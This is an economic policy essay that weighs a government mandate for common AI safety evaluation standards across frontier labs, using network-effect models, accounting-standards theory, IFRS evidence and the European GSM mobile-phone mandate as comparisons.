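|---|---|---|
| n | Number of labs | 6 |
| c | Value of each matched pair of labs, to everyone | To be found |
| P | Pairs that would match without a mandate | Varies |
| q | Average quality of the tests labs would choose | 10 |
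| s | Quality of the mandated standard | 8 |
| K | Cost of running the mandate | 6 |

Without a mandate, the total value is nq + cP. With one, every lab uses a standard of quality s and every pair matches. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the same formula that Shy gives for the number of connections between telephone subscribers, so the total is ns + cn(n − 1)/2 − K. The mandate is better if

c × (n(n − 1)/2 − P) > n(q − s) + K.

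The left side is the value of the new matches. The right side is the quality the labs lose plus the cost of running the mandate. In the example, six labs lose 2 each and the mandate costs 6 to run, so the right side is 18.

Six labs form 15 pairs. Suppose that without a mandate three labs would share one test, two would share another and the last would use its own. The first group has three matching pairs and the second has one, so P is 4 and the mandate adds 11 pairs. The mandate is worthwhile if c is more than 18/11, or about 1.64. If five labs would share a test and only one would stay out, P is 10 and the mandate adds five pairs, so c has to be more than 18/5, or 3.6.

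| Grouping without a mandate | Pairs already matched | Pairs the mandate adds | c must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six different tests | 0 | 15 | 1.2 |
| Groups of 3, 2 and 1 | 4 | 11 | 1.64 |
| Two groups of 3 | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Groups of 5 and 1 | 10 | 5 | 3.6 |

The mandate should be credited only with matching that would not have happened anyway. Crediting it with all 15 pairs would put the threshold at 1.2 in every row.

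The last lab to join still adds the most comparisons, but in the 5 and 1 grouping all six labs have to accept a worse test to get them. (A law that adopted the five labs' own test would avoid most of this loss, if the government could tell that the test was good enough.)

Five of the six labs might also oppose a mandate that raises the total. Suppose c is 3.7, the two labs in each pair share that value equally, and the government pays the running cost. Each of the five labs gains one match, worth 1.85, and loses 2 in quality. The sixth gains five matches, worth 9.25, and also loses 2. The total rises by 0.5 after the running cost, but each of the five labs is worse off by 0.15. Van Hove (2014) similarly argues that a large telephone or computer network may have little reason to connect with a small one, even if the total gain is substantial, because its members care about their own share.

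### What would happen without the mandate

P is a forecast, and it probably differs a great deal between the layers of a standard. If the major labs already share SecureBio's virology test, a law requiring it would add few pairs. Report formats seem to match less. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examines model cards, the information sheets that developers publish with their models, for models anyone can download. Whether a card contained safety terms depended more on the developer than on the model's popularity or technical features. The paper calls the resulting information "fragmented and noncomparable". Not all of these developers are frontier labs, but the finding suggests that P for report formats may be low.

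P can also change while a mandate is in force. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) simulates how AI researchers come to share benchmarks. At each step, one evaluator arrives and either publishes a new benchmark or picks an existing one. Evaluators are drawn to benchmarks that others already cite and use, but heavy reuse makes a benchmark less attractive. Use was less concentrated when new benchmarks appeared more often, while penalising reuse had a smaller effect. This is one reason P might stay low in a field that keeps producing new tests, though the simulation doesn't predict what the main labs will do.

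Suppose a mandate lasts five years and has the same costs every year. Without it, the labs would stay in groups of 3, 2 and 1 for two years and then settle into groups of 5 and 1. The mandate adds 11 pairs in each of the first two years and 5 in each of the other three, or 37 in all, at a total cost of 90. The mandate is worthwhile only if c is more than 2.43. A government that assumed the first grouping would last would wrongly put this threshold at 1.64. This calculation holds the quality gap fixed, but the gap may well grow as the mandated test ages.

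The value of q also depends on what the government would do instead. Suppose the six labs' tests have qualities of 12, 12, 12, 10, 9 and 5, which average 10. A mandated standard of quality 8 and a quality floor of 8 would both improve testing at the weakest lab, but the floor wouldn't make any other lab's test worse. The floor would raise the average to 10.5, so the mandate would have to make up for a gap of 2.5 per lab. The threshold in the 3, 2 and 1 grouping then rises from 1.64 to 1.91, leaving aside the cost of enforcing the floor.

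### If labs can keep their own tests

The calculations so far assume an exclusive standard. Under an additive one, no lab gives up quality, but each has to run an extra test. Suppose the test costs each lab 0.5 in staff and time. The total cost is then 6 × 0.5 + 6 = 9, half that of the exclusive standard. To justify the additive standard, c must be more than 0.82 in the 3, 2 and 1 grouping and more than 1.8 in the 5 and 1 grouping.

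Economists call this arrangement, in which a user adopts several incompatible systems at once, multi-homing. Farrell and Simcoe give the example of shops that accept several kinds of payment card. Multi-homing preserves variety, but a single system becomes more attractive as each one becomes harder to adopt. For a lab, the loss from adopting another test may be much more than 0.5 if all the tests must fit into the same few days before a release. An additive test that took enough time from a lab's own testing to cause a loss of 2 would be no better than an exclusive one.

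An additive standard might also produce a smaller gain, because a rival or a customer may not know which result to believe when a lab's own test and the common test disagree. If the additive standard yields only half the value of each new match, c must be above 1.64 in the 3, 2 and 1 grouping to justify it, the same threshold as for the exclusive standard. Above that threshold the exclusive standard is better, because its gain and its loss are both twice as large. If both standards produce the full gain, the additive standard is always better in this example.

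Labs could become partly comparable without a common test. Farrell and Simcoe discuss converters, which let people use two incompatible systems together, often with some loss of performance. For evaluations, a converter could be a formula that links the scores on two tests. If converters gave every unmatched pair half the value of a match, the exclusive mandate in the 3, 2 and 1 grouping would gain only the other half, and c would have to exceed 3.27. This calculation ignores the cost of the converters and assumes that two tests of the same danger are similar enough to link, which may be wrong if they measure different skills.

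### Whether every match is worth the same

The inequality gives each new pair the same value, c. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, made the same assumption when he proposed that a network's value grows with the square of its number of users. This assumption makes a mandate easier to justify when there are many labs, because the number of pairs rises much faster than the number of labs that lose quality. If no labs match beforehand and the other figures stay the same, c has to be more than 4 with three labs, 1.2 with six and about 0.58 with ten.

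Odlyzko (2005) considers it a fallacy to treat all connections as equally valuable. He and two co-authors proposed that the value of a network of n users is proportional to n log n, which grows more slowly than the n² of the square law. Van Hove (2016) points out that critics of the square law offered no data from real networks, and concludes from re-examined data that it fits better. *The functional form of network effects* models a telephone network and finds that the value to each user rises linearly only under certain conditions. Otherwise it may follow an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

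The gains from adding participants can also stop. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Confronting the Limits of Networks* gives the example of Napster, a service for sharing music files. It had about 5 million users in early 2000, and by then a new user was unlikely to add a song the network lacked. Comparisons between labs might reach a similar limit, because a regulator that can already compare a new model with two well-understood ones may learn little from a third.

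The threshold depends heavily on the choice of shape. In the table below, the n log n row is scaled so that two matched labs are still worth c. In the last row, each lab in a pair gains half of c, and a lab gains nothing after its second match.

| How the gain grows | c must exceed, groups of 3, 2 and 1 | c must exceed, groups of 5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair adds c | 1.64 | 3.6 |
| n log n | 4.11 | 9.23 |
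| Nothing after a lab's second match | 9 | 18 |

The figures in the last row are high because most labs already have the matches they need. In the 3, 2 and 1 grouping, existing matches are worth 4c and a full set is worth only 6c, so the mandate adds 2c but loses 18.

Some pairs also matter more than others. Suppose three of the six labs are far ahead, and a match between any two of them is worth 3c. If those three already share a test, the mandate adds 11c, as before. If each is in a different group, the mandate adds 17c and the threshold falls to about 1.06. A government would therefore want to know which labs already match, as well as how many.

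Other gains may appear only when every lab takes part. An agreement to pause, for example, could collapse if a single lab refused to recognise the common test. If the whole gain depends on all six labs using the same standard, it must exceed 18 in total to justify the mandate, whether the labs start in groups of 3, 2 and 1 or in groups of 5 and 1. A gain of 20 would be enough for both groupings. If the same 20 were spread evenly over the 15 pairs of labs, the mandate would add less than 15 in the first grouping and less than 7 in the second, which is too little in either. The case for compelling a last holdout is therefore much stronger for a pause than for a table of comparable scores.

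### Using the inequality without measurements

Nobody has measured any of these values, and some would be very hard to measure.

Economists can estimate network effects when people pay for them. Shy reports that Brynjolfsson and Kemerer found that a 1% larger base of existing users went with a 0.75% higher price for a software package. Products that followed the popular menu design of Lotus, a spreadsheet program, cost 46% more on average. There is no such market price for being able to compare two labs' biological tests. Even the effects of ordinary networks can remain unmeasured. Metcalfe concedes in *Metcalfe’s Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networking* that nobody had estimated the constant in his own law.

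Estimates of how much standards in general contribute to productivity can't give a value for one mandatory test. *The Economics of Standardization* (Swann, 2010) reviews studies of the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Canada and Australia, and concludes that growth in the number of standards may account for between an eighth and a quarter of productivity growth. Those figures cover whole economies and many kinds of standards, and Swann warns that they are uncertain because a standard can affect the economy in many ways.

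The quality of a standard is no easier to estimate. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports interviews with people who develop AI safety benchmarks. They described continuing doubts about whether scores reflect behaviour outside the test, and difficulty getting different people to label the test data consistently. One said it was generally unclear what a good or bad score meant. If developers cannot say how well their tests measure danger, a government will struggle to tell whether the mandated standard deserves an 8 or a 5.

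The model also leaves out how people react to a standard. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) argues that formal game models become unworkable as the actors become more varied and influence one another in more ways. It proposes a simulation with six types of actor, including evaluators, regulators and the media. Unlike the inequality, such a simulation could represent how labs, buyers and regulators respond to a new test, but its results would depend on many more unchecked assumptions.

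The inequality is still useful for identifying which disagreements matter. Suppose one adviser thinks c is 2 and another thinks it is 3. If the labs would otherwise form groups of 3, 2 and 1, both advisers should support the mandate, because both values are above the threshold of 1.64. If the labs would form groups of 5 and 1, the threshold rises to 3.6 and both should oppose it. In these cases, the advisers need to find out how many labs would match anyway, and don't need to agree on c.

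If no measurement exists, an expert can still give a rough estimate. For the mandate to be worthwhile in the 3, 2 and 1 grouping, a matched pair has to be worth about 0.82 times the quality that one lab gives up. An official could ask a biosecurity expert how much worse a lab's test could become before the loss outweighed being able to compare that lab with one other. The answer would be a judgement, but about the right trade-off. The official could also start from a guess at c. If c is 2, the mandate is worthwhile only while the quality gap is below about 2.67 per lab.

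Some comparisons need very little data. Farrell and Simcoe observe that government involvement is fairly uncontroversial when coordination brings large gains and there is little doubt about which option is better, as with the side of the road people drive on. In that case q and s are about equal, so the gain has to exceed only the running cost. A common report format is close to this case because each lab keeps its own test. With no quality gap and the other figures unchanged, c has to exceed only 0.55 in the 3, 2 and 1 grouping, compared with 1.64 for the exclusive test.

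## When uniform reporting rules are better than discretion

Governments faced a similar choice earlier with company accounts. If all companies report by the same rules, investors can use the reports more easily, but a company can no longer pick the method that best suits its business. Chen, Lewis and colleagues give the closest formal treatment of the argument for a common evaluation standard in *Uniform Versus Discretionary Regimes in Reporting Information with Unverifiable Precision* (2017), a revision of their 2014 working paper, *The Social Value of Accounting Standards*. Their model deals with how firms report, not whether they report.

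### Why a reliable firm might make its report harder to use

In the model, each firm publishes a figure about its own condition, such as a bank's estimate of how many of its loans will go unpaid. The firm knows how reliable the figure is, but readers such as lenders, investors and suppliers don't know and can't check. Each reader also has some private information and must decide how far to commit to the firm, for example how much to lend it.

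A reader has two aims. One is to match the decision to the firm's true condition. The other is to match what other readers do, because lending to a firm is safer when its suppliers and customers keep dealing with it. Chen and colleagues write the reader's payoff as

(1 − ρ)(ve − e²/2) + ρ(ēe − e²/2),

where e is the reader's action, v is the firm's true condition and ē is the average action of all readers. The number ρ, which lies between 0 and 1/2, is the weight on the second aim. The best action is (1 − ρ) times the reader's estimate of v, plus ρ times the reader's estimate of ē. Economists call decisions that reinforce one another in this way strategic complements.

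A published report helps with both aims, since other readers have seen it too. But readers rely on it less than would be best for them as a group, because a reader who follows it becomes easier for others to predict and gets no reward for that. Suppose ρ is 0.3 and everyone knows that the report is twice as precise as a reader's own information, where precision is the inverse of the variance of the error. Readers then give the report a weight of 0.74, although 0.83 would be best for the group.

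The firm therefore has a reason to exaggerate, even though firms in this model want only what is best for their readers. If readers believed the report was three times as precise as their own information, they would give it a weight of 0.81, which is much closer to 0.83. Readers know a less reliable firm would make the same claim, so they don't believe it from anyone. A firm whose figures are that precise has to prove it by doing something the less reliable firm wouldn't copy.

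In the model, the reliable firm limits how many readers can use its report, which in practice might mean using technical language or a complicated layout. This hurts any firm's readers, because those who can't use the report rely on their own information and act differently from the rest. It hurts them less when the report is very precise, because the two groups' actions then differ less. The reliable firm can therefore exclude just enough readers to make imitation pointless. The remaining readers learn that the report is reliable, but the excluded readers can't use it.

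A uniform rule requires all firms to report in the same way, which by the model's assumption lets every reader use every report. Firms can no longer signal their reliability, so readers treat each report as having average reliability. They rely too little on the best reports and too much on the worst, but no firm has a reason to exclude readers.

### When the uniform rule wins

Chen and colleagues compare the two systems in a schematic diagram without numbers, but their formulas can be used to calculate an example. Suppose half the firms have reports twice as precise as a reader's own information, and the other half have reports that are even more precise. The losses in the table measure how far readers fall short of what they could achieve if they knew every firm's true condition, scaled so that the loss is 1 if nobody can use any report.

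| ρ | Precision of the reliable firms' reports | Readers a reliable firm leaves out | Loss with a uniform rule | Loss with discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.150 | 0.155 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 0.3% | 0.118 | 0.118 |
| 0.3 | 20 | None | 0.101 | 0.098 |
| 0.1 | 3 | None | 0.251 | 0.249 |

The uniform rule is better in the first row because knowing which firms are reliable reduces the loss by only 0.0003, while the signal that conveys this knowledge adds 0.0048 to it.

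In the third row, the reliable firms' reports are so much more precise that the other firms don't want to imitate them. Readers who believed a report was 20 times as precise as their own information would give it a weight of 0.97. If the report were really only twice as precise, its ideal weight would be 0.83, and 0.97 is further from that than the 0.74 it would get if the firm told the truth. Readers can therefore believe firms that announce how reliable they are, and discretion does better than uniform rules. Discretion also does better in the fourth row, because readers there care little about matching one another. They already give reports almost the ideal weight, so a firm has little to gain from exaggerating. The differences between the two systems are small throughout, at about 3% in the first row.

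The uniform rule is therefore better than discretion only under three conditions. Readers must be unable to verify reliability, since otherwise no firm would need to signal it. Readers' decisions must also strongly reinforce one another, and the differences in reliability must not be too large.

The two versions of the paper seem to state the third condition differently, but both statements can be true. The 2014 paper favours uniform rules when reliability varies relatively little between firms, while the abstract of the 2017 article says that they can help when reliability varies. If all firms were equally reliable, they would have nothing to signal, and uniform rules and discretion would give the same result. If firms differ a little, the loss from signalling is greater than the value of the information. If they differ greatly, the information is worth more and the loss is smaller. Schantl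 and Wagenhofer (2021), whose model appears below, also read the 2017 article as favouring uniform rules when the differences are small.

Uniform rules are also better, according to the article, when a firm is likely to be reliable, because more firms then have to pay for the signal. The two systems are about equal in the second row of the table, but the uniform rule would win by 0.081 to 0.082 if four-fifths of firms were reliable.

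Firms might agree to a uniform rule before they know how reliable their figures will be, but some would later want to break it. In the first row, a reliable firm's readers lose 0.130 under the rule. By breaking the rule and leaving out about 0.3% of its readers, the firm could convince the rest that it was reliable and reduce the loss to 0.127. But once reliable firms did this, readers would recognise the remaining firms as unreliable, which would give those firms more reason to imitate the reliable ones. The reliable firms would then have to leave out 0.9% of readers, and the loss would rise to 0.133, higher than under the rule. Chen and colleagues conclude that the rule must be enforced, and suggest this is one reason governments often make accounting standards compulsory.

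In the model, the argument for a common standard requires that one reader's best decision depend on what the others decide. Chen and colleagues stress that it is not enough for the reports to be useful to many readers.

The result also requires matching to benefit society as well as the individual. In an earlier model by Morris and Shin, people try to guess what others will do, as in a contest to predict the most popular choice, and more precise public information can leave everyone worse off. *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (2022) finds that this is more likely when people can choose what private information to gather, because public information then crowds out private information.

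A more informative common report may not always make joint action easier. In a laboratory experiment, Banerjee and Maier (2016) varied how detailed public information was. *Public Information Precision and Coordination Failure* reports that when the news was bad, more detail made participants less likely to coordinate, especially when their payoffs depended strongly on one another. The experiment was about economic prospects, so it doesn't show how labs would react to a detailed report of a dangerous capability.

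### Readers with limited attention

A common method can also help readers whose decisions are unrelated, because they have fewer methods to learn. Hu and Wu (2025) model this in *Rational Inattention and Social Value of Standardization*. In their model, each firm has a method that measures its business best, and any other method adds error. Investors have a fixed amount of attention for learning the methods before the reports arrive. If several firms share a method, investors can learn it once and understand all of those firms better.

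A common reporting method is best when investors have a moderate amount of attention. If they have very little, they can't learn even one method well, so the benefit of sharing a method is smaller than the loss in accuracy. If they have plenty, they can study every method, so sharing one saves them little effort.

Even then, a mandate may be unnecessary. At the lower end of the middle range, a firm that went back to its own method would get so little attention from investors that it prefers to keep the common one. At the upper end, investors would make the effort to learn a lone firm's method, so a firm has reason to abandon the common one. It does not consider that this draws attention away from the method all the other firms use. Hu and Wu find that a mandate helps only at this upper end.

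In Hu and Wu's model, a mandate is never needed with only two firms. The result was different in the two-lab game because one lab had to adopt the other's test and bear the whole loss. Hu and Wu's best common method is equally far from each firm's own method, so both firms have the same interest in keeping to it. A mandate is also unnecessary with infinitely many firms, because a firm that left the common method would get almost no attention. Frontier AI, with perhaps half a dozen leading labs, is between these extremes.

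For some levels of attention, it is best for one large group of firms to share a method and for each remaining firm to use its own. Having five labs share a standard while a sixth holds out could therefore be the best outcome, even though it looks like a failure to get everyone to adopt the standard.

### Rules that inspectors can enforce

In accounting, a rule sets a specific requirement for everyone, while a principle states an aim and leaves firms to judge how it applies to them. Schantl and Wagenhofer compare the two in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*. In their model, an entrepreneur wants investors to fund a project that costs 1. A risky project pays 2 if it succeeds, so it is worth funding if its chance of success is above 50%. A safer project pays 1.5 if it succeeds, so it needs a chance above about 67%. Only the entrepreneur knows the type of project and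 its chance of success, and she reports whether that chance is above an official benchmark.

A principle allows different benchmarks for risky and safer projects, but a rule sets one benchmark for both. Suppose the rule requires a 60% chance of success. A risky project with a 55% chance and an expected return of 1.1 would fail the benchmark, while a safer project with a 62% chance and an expected return of only 0.93 would pass.

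The principle is more accurate but harder to enforce, because an inspector has to find out what type of project it is as well as its chance of success. With a limited budget, this weakens deterrence. If penalties for misreporting are low, Schantl and Wagenhofer find that the principle can't work at all. If penalties are somewhat higher, the rule may still be better because it deters misreporting more strongly. The principle wins once penalties are high. (Very high penalties can backfire if inspectors sometimes punish firms that have complied.)

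For AI, a principle might tell labs to test for biological dangers with the best methods available for each model. A rule might prescribe the questions, the harness and the number of attempts. An inspector can check fairly easily whether a lab followed the rule, but needs nearly as much expertise as the lab to check whether it followed the principle. A new regulator with few experts and weak penalties may therefore do better with a cruder rule, and could move towards principles as it gained staff and power. The same reasoning makes a single international standard less attractive, because countries differ in their ability to enforce it. Schantl and Wagenhofer warn that common accounting standards can make investment less efficient when enforcement is unequal.

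### Evidence from international accounting

Governments have replaced national accounting methods with a common one. Many countries have adopted International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), and the European Union made them mandatory.

Chen and colleagues cite three studies of different possible benefits. Li examined whether the European mandate lowered companies' cost of equity, the return that investors demand. Landsman, Maydew and Thornock examined whether share prices responded more strongly to profit announcements, a sign that the announcements had become more informative. Yip and Young examined whether companies' accounts became more comparable. According to Chen and colleagues, such studies tend to find larger benefits where enforcement appears to be strong.

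*The economics of disclosure and financial reporting regulation* reports that IFRS made accounts more comparable and in some cases made shares easier to trade and capital easier to raise. The gains varied between firms and countries and depended heavily on enforcement, auditing and local institutions.

It is harder to say how much of the gain came from the common standards themselves. Schantl and Wagenhofer note that the European Union also tried to harmonise enforcement when it made IFRS mandatory. Better enforcement may explain part of any later improvement in accounts, and it might have improved accounts under national standards too. More studies of the same event would not necessarily settle this. Leuz (2015), in slides for a forum of accounting doctoral students, warned that adding studies doesn't help much when they all share the same weakness.

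Leuz also pointed out that comparability inherently benefits others. When one company adopts the common standard, investors can use its accounts to judge other companies. A study that compares companies that switched with companies that didn't may therefore miss part of the gain, because the companies that didn't switch also benefit. *By What Criteria Do We Evaluate Accounting* likewise uses IFRS to show why it is a mistake to judge an economy-wide change by its effects on individual firms. Leuz concluded that researchers could say very little about whether disclosure rules made society better off overall.

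The evidence that rules work better when enforced fits Chen and colleagues' model, but it also fits almost any theory of regulation. A more specific test would compare firms whose readers depend closely on one another with firms whose readers decide separately. Chen and colleagues expect a global standard to matter more for banks and insurers that operate worldwide than for small local firms.

### Whose decisions interlock in AI

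Labs considering whether to hold back together may be the readers whose decisions depend most on one another. Each lab has to judge how far to trust a rival's test, but it can't easily find out how hard the rival tried to get the best performance from its AI system. This is close to the situation in the theoretical model, with one lab as the firm and the others as its readers.

But a pause is not much like a loan, because a lender can lend slightly more or less, while a lab often has to choose between releasing an AI system and holding it back. The model also assumes that ρ is below 1/2, so readers always care more about the facts than about what other readers do. A lab that would stop only if every rival stopped may not fit that assumption. The model is therefore more useful for identifying who might benefit from a uniform report than for predicting how much they would benefit.

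Regulators' decisions also depend on one another, though probably less. A government may worry that restricting a model will drive investment abroad, but it has less reason to worry if other governments impose the same restriction. An insurer mainly needs to know how large its own losses could be, but when several insurers have to share a large risk, each may be more willing to take part if the others do.

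Customers, by contrast, can usually choose a model well without knowing what other customers will choose, as when a hospital wants software to summarise patients' notes. Customers may outnumber all the other readers, but their numbers don't matter in Chen and colleagues' argument. A mandate for their benefit would have to be justified by the attention it saves, and many customers have too little attention to study even one test properly. Hu and Wu's argument applies better to government institutes, whose staff can learn several tests in depth but perhaps not every lab's.

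The signals also differ. Leaving out readers only destroys value, so a rule that prevents it saves something. A lab that wants to show that its tests are reliable can instead hire outside evaluators or build a harder test, as OpenAI did with Astra. These steps are expensive, but they also produce evidence about the model. An exclusive standard that left no place for such evidence could do more harm than the accounting model suggests. (A lab might also restrict a biological report to keep it away from attackers, in which case the restriction says nothing about how reliable the report is.)

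How much labs differ in reliability is unknown. If one lab tests thoroughly and another hardly tests at all, the model suggests discretion is better, because readers badly need to know which lab is which. A quality floor could reduce this difference and so bring the labs closer to the conditions in which a uniform report is worthwhile.

Chen and colleagues' model differs most from the AI case in assuming no conflicts of interest. Its firms exaggerate only to help readers coordinate. An AI lab can earn more if its model looks safe, whether or not that helps anyone else, so outsiders have reason to doubt its claims even when their decisions don't depend on each other. Schantl and Wagenhofer summarise a study by Dye and Verrecchia that includes such conflicts. It found that uniform standards worked better when a company's current owners had an interest in misleading future ones, while discretion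 worked better when the conflict was between the owners and their manager. The relation between a lab and the public looks more like the first case, which favours uniformity for a reason other than coordination.

Another study they describe, by Gao and co-authors, favours combining a fixed rule with discretion. When the measurable evidence is unfavourable, the rule should stop the manager from reporting good news. When the evidence is favourable, the manager's judgement should count as well, because it may draw on information that the measurements miss. Under an AI law built on this pattern, a lab could not use its own judgement to override a bad result on the common test, but after a good result it would still have to weigh whatever else it knew about the model.

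## Whether labs would agree on a standard without a mandate

The second premise of the argument for a mandate is that labs won't agree on a common standard on their own, or will take too long to do so. Economists have studied how firms agree on standards for telephones, modems and video discs, and AI labs and evaluators have begun to reach some agreements of their own.

### How standards arise

Firms that want a common standard can compete to set one, negotiate one in a committee, or follow one that a powerful party imposes. Farrell and Simcoe compare the strengths and weaknesses of these routes.

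In a market contest, each firm tries to win early users in the hope that later ones will follow. A standard can emerge quickly this way, but buyers who fear choosing the losing standard may wait. Farrell and Simcoe cite Dranove and Gandal's finding that the announcement of DIVX, a rival video disc, slowed DVD adoption for a while. A contest can also show that there is room for more than one standard. Bluetooth began as a standard for home networks, lost that market to Wi-Fi and came to be used in headsets and keyboards instead.

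Labs probably face little market pressure to adopt a common test. People who bought a player for a losing disc format could end up with a useless machine, but customers lose nothing so obvious when a lab chooses an unusual biology test.

Standards committees compare designs openly and tend to care about technical quality. Most officially recognised committees approve a standard only by a large majority and after answering objections. They usually can't force anyone to use the standard, but their approval signals that members intend to. Farrell and Simcoe describe a model by Farrell and Saloner in which a committee reaches agreement more often than a market contest does, but more slowly. Delays also grow as the commercial stakes rise. Simcoe found that the committee that writes the internet's main protocols slowed down as the internet became a commercial platform.

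A committee can avoid some delay by starting before firms have committed to rival designs. It can also agree on a framework that leaves the disputed parts open, but the firms' products may then be only partly compatible.

A dominant firm, a large customer or a government can end a deadlock by choosing a standard. For example, film studios helped settle the contest between Blu-ray and HD-DVD. A government can act quickly, but Farrell and Simcoe warn that it may lack expertise, serve the interests of the firms it regulates, or cause lock-in.

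### Why firms may keep a standard they would all like to replace

Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, find that the benefits of a common standard can trap an industry in an obsolete one when firms have incomplete information. They call this excess inertia, and find that it can't happen if firms have identical preferences and complete information.

With complete information, labs can reason backwards from the last one to switch. Suppose six labs share an old test, and each would prefer all six to use a new one. If five have switched, the sixth will follow, because it doesn't want to be alone on the old test. The fifth lab can foresee this, so it will switch once four others have. The same reasoning applies to each earlier lab, so the first can switch expecting the other five to follow.

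Suppose there are two labs and neither knows what the other wants. A keen lab gains 2 if both switch to the new test and loses 3 if it switches alone, while a reluctant lab never switches. Each lab thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is keen. A keen lab that moves first can expect 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, so it waits. If both labs are keen, both wait and keep using the old test, although both want to replace it. A keen lab would move first only if it thought the chance that the other was keen was above 60%.

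Farrell and Saloner also discuss how far communication can solve the problem. In the two-lab example, talking is enough if a reluctant lab would be worse off when its rival left the old test. The reluctant lab then has no reason to pretend it wants to switch, so a lab that does want to switch can believe what it hears. But a lab that gains from its rival being alone on the new test might claim to want the switch and then keep using the old one. Labs that compete for the same customers have some reason to worry about this.

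Uncertainty about whether other labs will follow is a bigger obstacle to switching when there are more labs. Suppose the first of six labs to switch gains 2 if all five others follow and loses 3 otherwise. Even if each of the others is independently 90% likely to be willing to follow, the chance that all five are is about 59%, just below the 60% the first lab needs to break even.

Moving first is much less risky under an additive standard, because a lab that moves alone keeps its old test and loses only the cost of the extra one. If that cost is 0.5 instead of 3, a keen lab in the two-lab example moves first whenever it thinks the other lab has more than a 20% chance of following. An additive standard is easier to justify imposing, but labs are also more likely to adopt it without a law.

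Economists disagree about how common excess inertia is. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which some consider an inferior layout that typists never managed to abandon. Farrell and Simcoe report that Liebowitz and Margolis dispute this evidence and think markets usually move to the best technology when the gain exceeds the cost of switching. Natural experiments that would settle the question are hard to find.

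Frontier labs mostly have no common standard to give up, but each has a record of results on its own tests. A lab that switches to a new test has to run it on older models as well or lose the comparison with them. The first lab to switch has to accept the extra testing or the lost comparison without knowing whether any other lab will follow.

### When a government should back one standard

A government that finds this too slow could support one of the competing standards. Cabral and Kretschmer show in *Standards battles and public policy* that the right one to support depends on how patient the government is.

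In their model, users arrive one at a time and choose between two standards. A user gets a benefit of 1 from the standard they favour and 0 from the other, plus w for each existing user of the standard they choose. Once one standard leads by more than 1/w users, the market has tipped, and every later user chooses the leader, even those who favour the other standard. Most users favour the better standard, but the government doesn't know which one it is. It can steer some adoptions towards either standard, for instance through subsidies or its own purchases.

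A very impatient government, one that cares only about current users, should back the leading standard if its lead is large, because each new user of that standard benefits more people than a new user of a rival standard would.

A very patient government, which cares only about future users, should back the lagging standard by enough to halve the lead. The leader is more likely to be the better standard, but if it is, it will probably win even after losing part of its lead. If the leader is the worse standard, the support gives the other one time to catch up.

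To apply their formulas, suppose 60% of users favour the better standard, the market tips when one standard is six users ahead, and the current lead is four.

| What the government does | Chance that the better standard wins |
|---|---|
| Steers two users to the leader | 83.5% |
| Nothing | 91.9% |
| Steers two users to the laggard | 94.2% |

Backing the leader tips the market at once, so the better standard wins only if it was already ahead. Backing the laggard earlier, when the lead was only two, would have raised the better standard's chance of winning to just 92.6%. Cabral and Kretschmer therefore find that a patient government should wait until the market is about to tip, while an impatient one that sees a clear leader should act immediately. A government between these extremes may do best to favour neither standard.

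Patience in this sense depends partly on how long the technology will last. Cabral and Kretschmer contrast colour television, which many future viewers would use, with digital audio tape, which they expected to have a short life. Test questions are also likely to be short-lived. OpenAI already thinks that two of the biology tests on which Astra crossed its warning line may have become too easy. If a government wants common questions, their model suggests it should quickly adopt a set that many labs already use, such as SecureBio's virology test. Report formats could last much longer, which is a reason to let several compete for a while.

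The danger is another reason for impatience. If a government expects a model to enable a serious attack within two years, a better test that arrives five years from now is of little use to it.

The case for waiting is also weaker in AI because adoption is weaker evidence of quality there than the model assumes. People who buy a phone soon learn whether it works, but a lab may choose a test because it is cheap to run or produces convenient scores. A government could therefore watch labs choose tests for years and learn little about which test measures danger best. It would probably learn more by paying for experiments that compare test scores with what people can do with an AI model's help.

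Even a brief intervention can have lasting effects. The US Navy chose light-water reactors for its submarines, and that design had become dominant by the time a civilian market for nuclear power emerged. Cabral and Kretschmer cite Cowan's report that experts considered it inferior to other designs. In a more successful case they cite, the US Department of Agriculture sponsored one method of pest control for a limited time, and farmers kept using it afterwards. Cowan and Gunby judged that method the best available.

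### Mobile telephones in Europe and the United States

In the 1990s, digital second-generation mobile networks replaced analogue ones. Europe imposed a single standard for them, GSM. American operators could choose among four: GSM, CDMA, TDMA and iDEN (Gandal, Salant and Waverman, *Standards in Wireless Telephone Networks*, 2003).

According to Cabral and Kretschmer, Europeans at first took up mobile phones faster than Americans, at roughly comparable prices, and could more easily use them outside their own operator's area. As the technology matured, adoption reached similar levels and roaming became almost seamless in both Europe and the United States. Bach (2000), in *International Cooperation and the Logic of Networks*, argues that GSM also gave European equipment makers a market large enough to produce cheaply at scale, which helped them become world leaders.

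But the next generation of networks used CDMA, a technology that had survived competition in the United States and that Europe had excluded from its second-generation networks. Europe adopted W-CDMA, which came largely from that technology, as the successor to its mandated standard. RCR Wireless' *U.S. cautious about EC plans for multiple standards* reports that the United Nations agency for telecommunications approved several standards, including W-CDMA and the American cdma2000.

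Economists draw different lessons from this, partly because they disagree about what caused Europe's early lead. *Wireless Infrastructure* (2015) attributes America's slow start to its cheap, reliable landlines. If that is right, Europe might have moved ahead even without a mandate. With only two regions to compare, it is hard to separate the effect of the mandate from that of the landlines.

They also disagree about innovation. *Evolving technologies and standards regulation* (Cabral and Salant, 2014) argues that a single standard weakens the incentive to do research, because every firm benefits from an improvement whether or not it paid for it. The paper finds conditions under which two incompatible standards are better for consumers and for society. On this view, American customers had to use incompatible networks, but their market sustained CDMA, a technology that Europeans later used.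 If the United States had also imposed GSM, CDMA might never have had a large enough market to show its value.

The verdict also depends on whose interests count most. Early phone buyers probably did better in Europe, while later customers everywhere benefited from CDMA. Cabral and Kretschmer suggest that either one government made a mistake or the two had different aims.

*Intervention versus Inter-Platform Competition* warns governments against trying to repeat GSM's success. It finds that many standards emerge without official help, and that standards bodies mainly confirm what the market has already chosen. When officials choose for themselves, they may pick the wrong technology.

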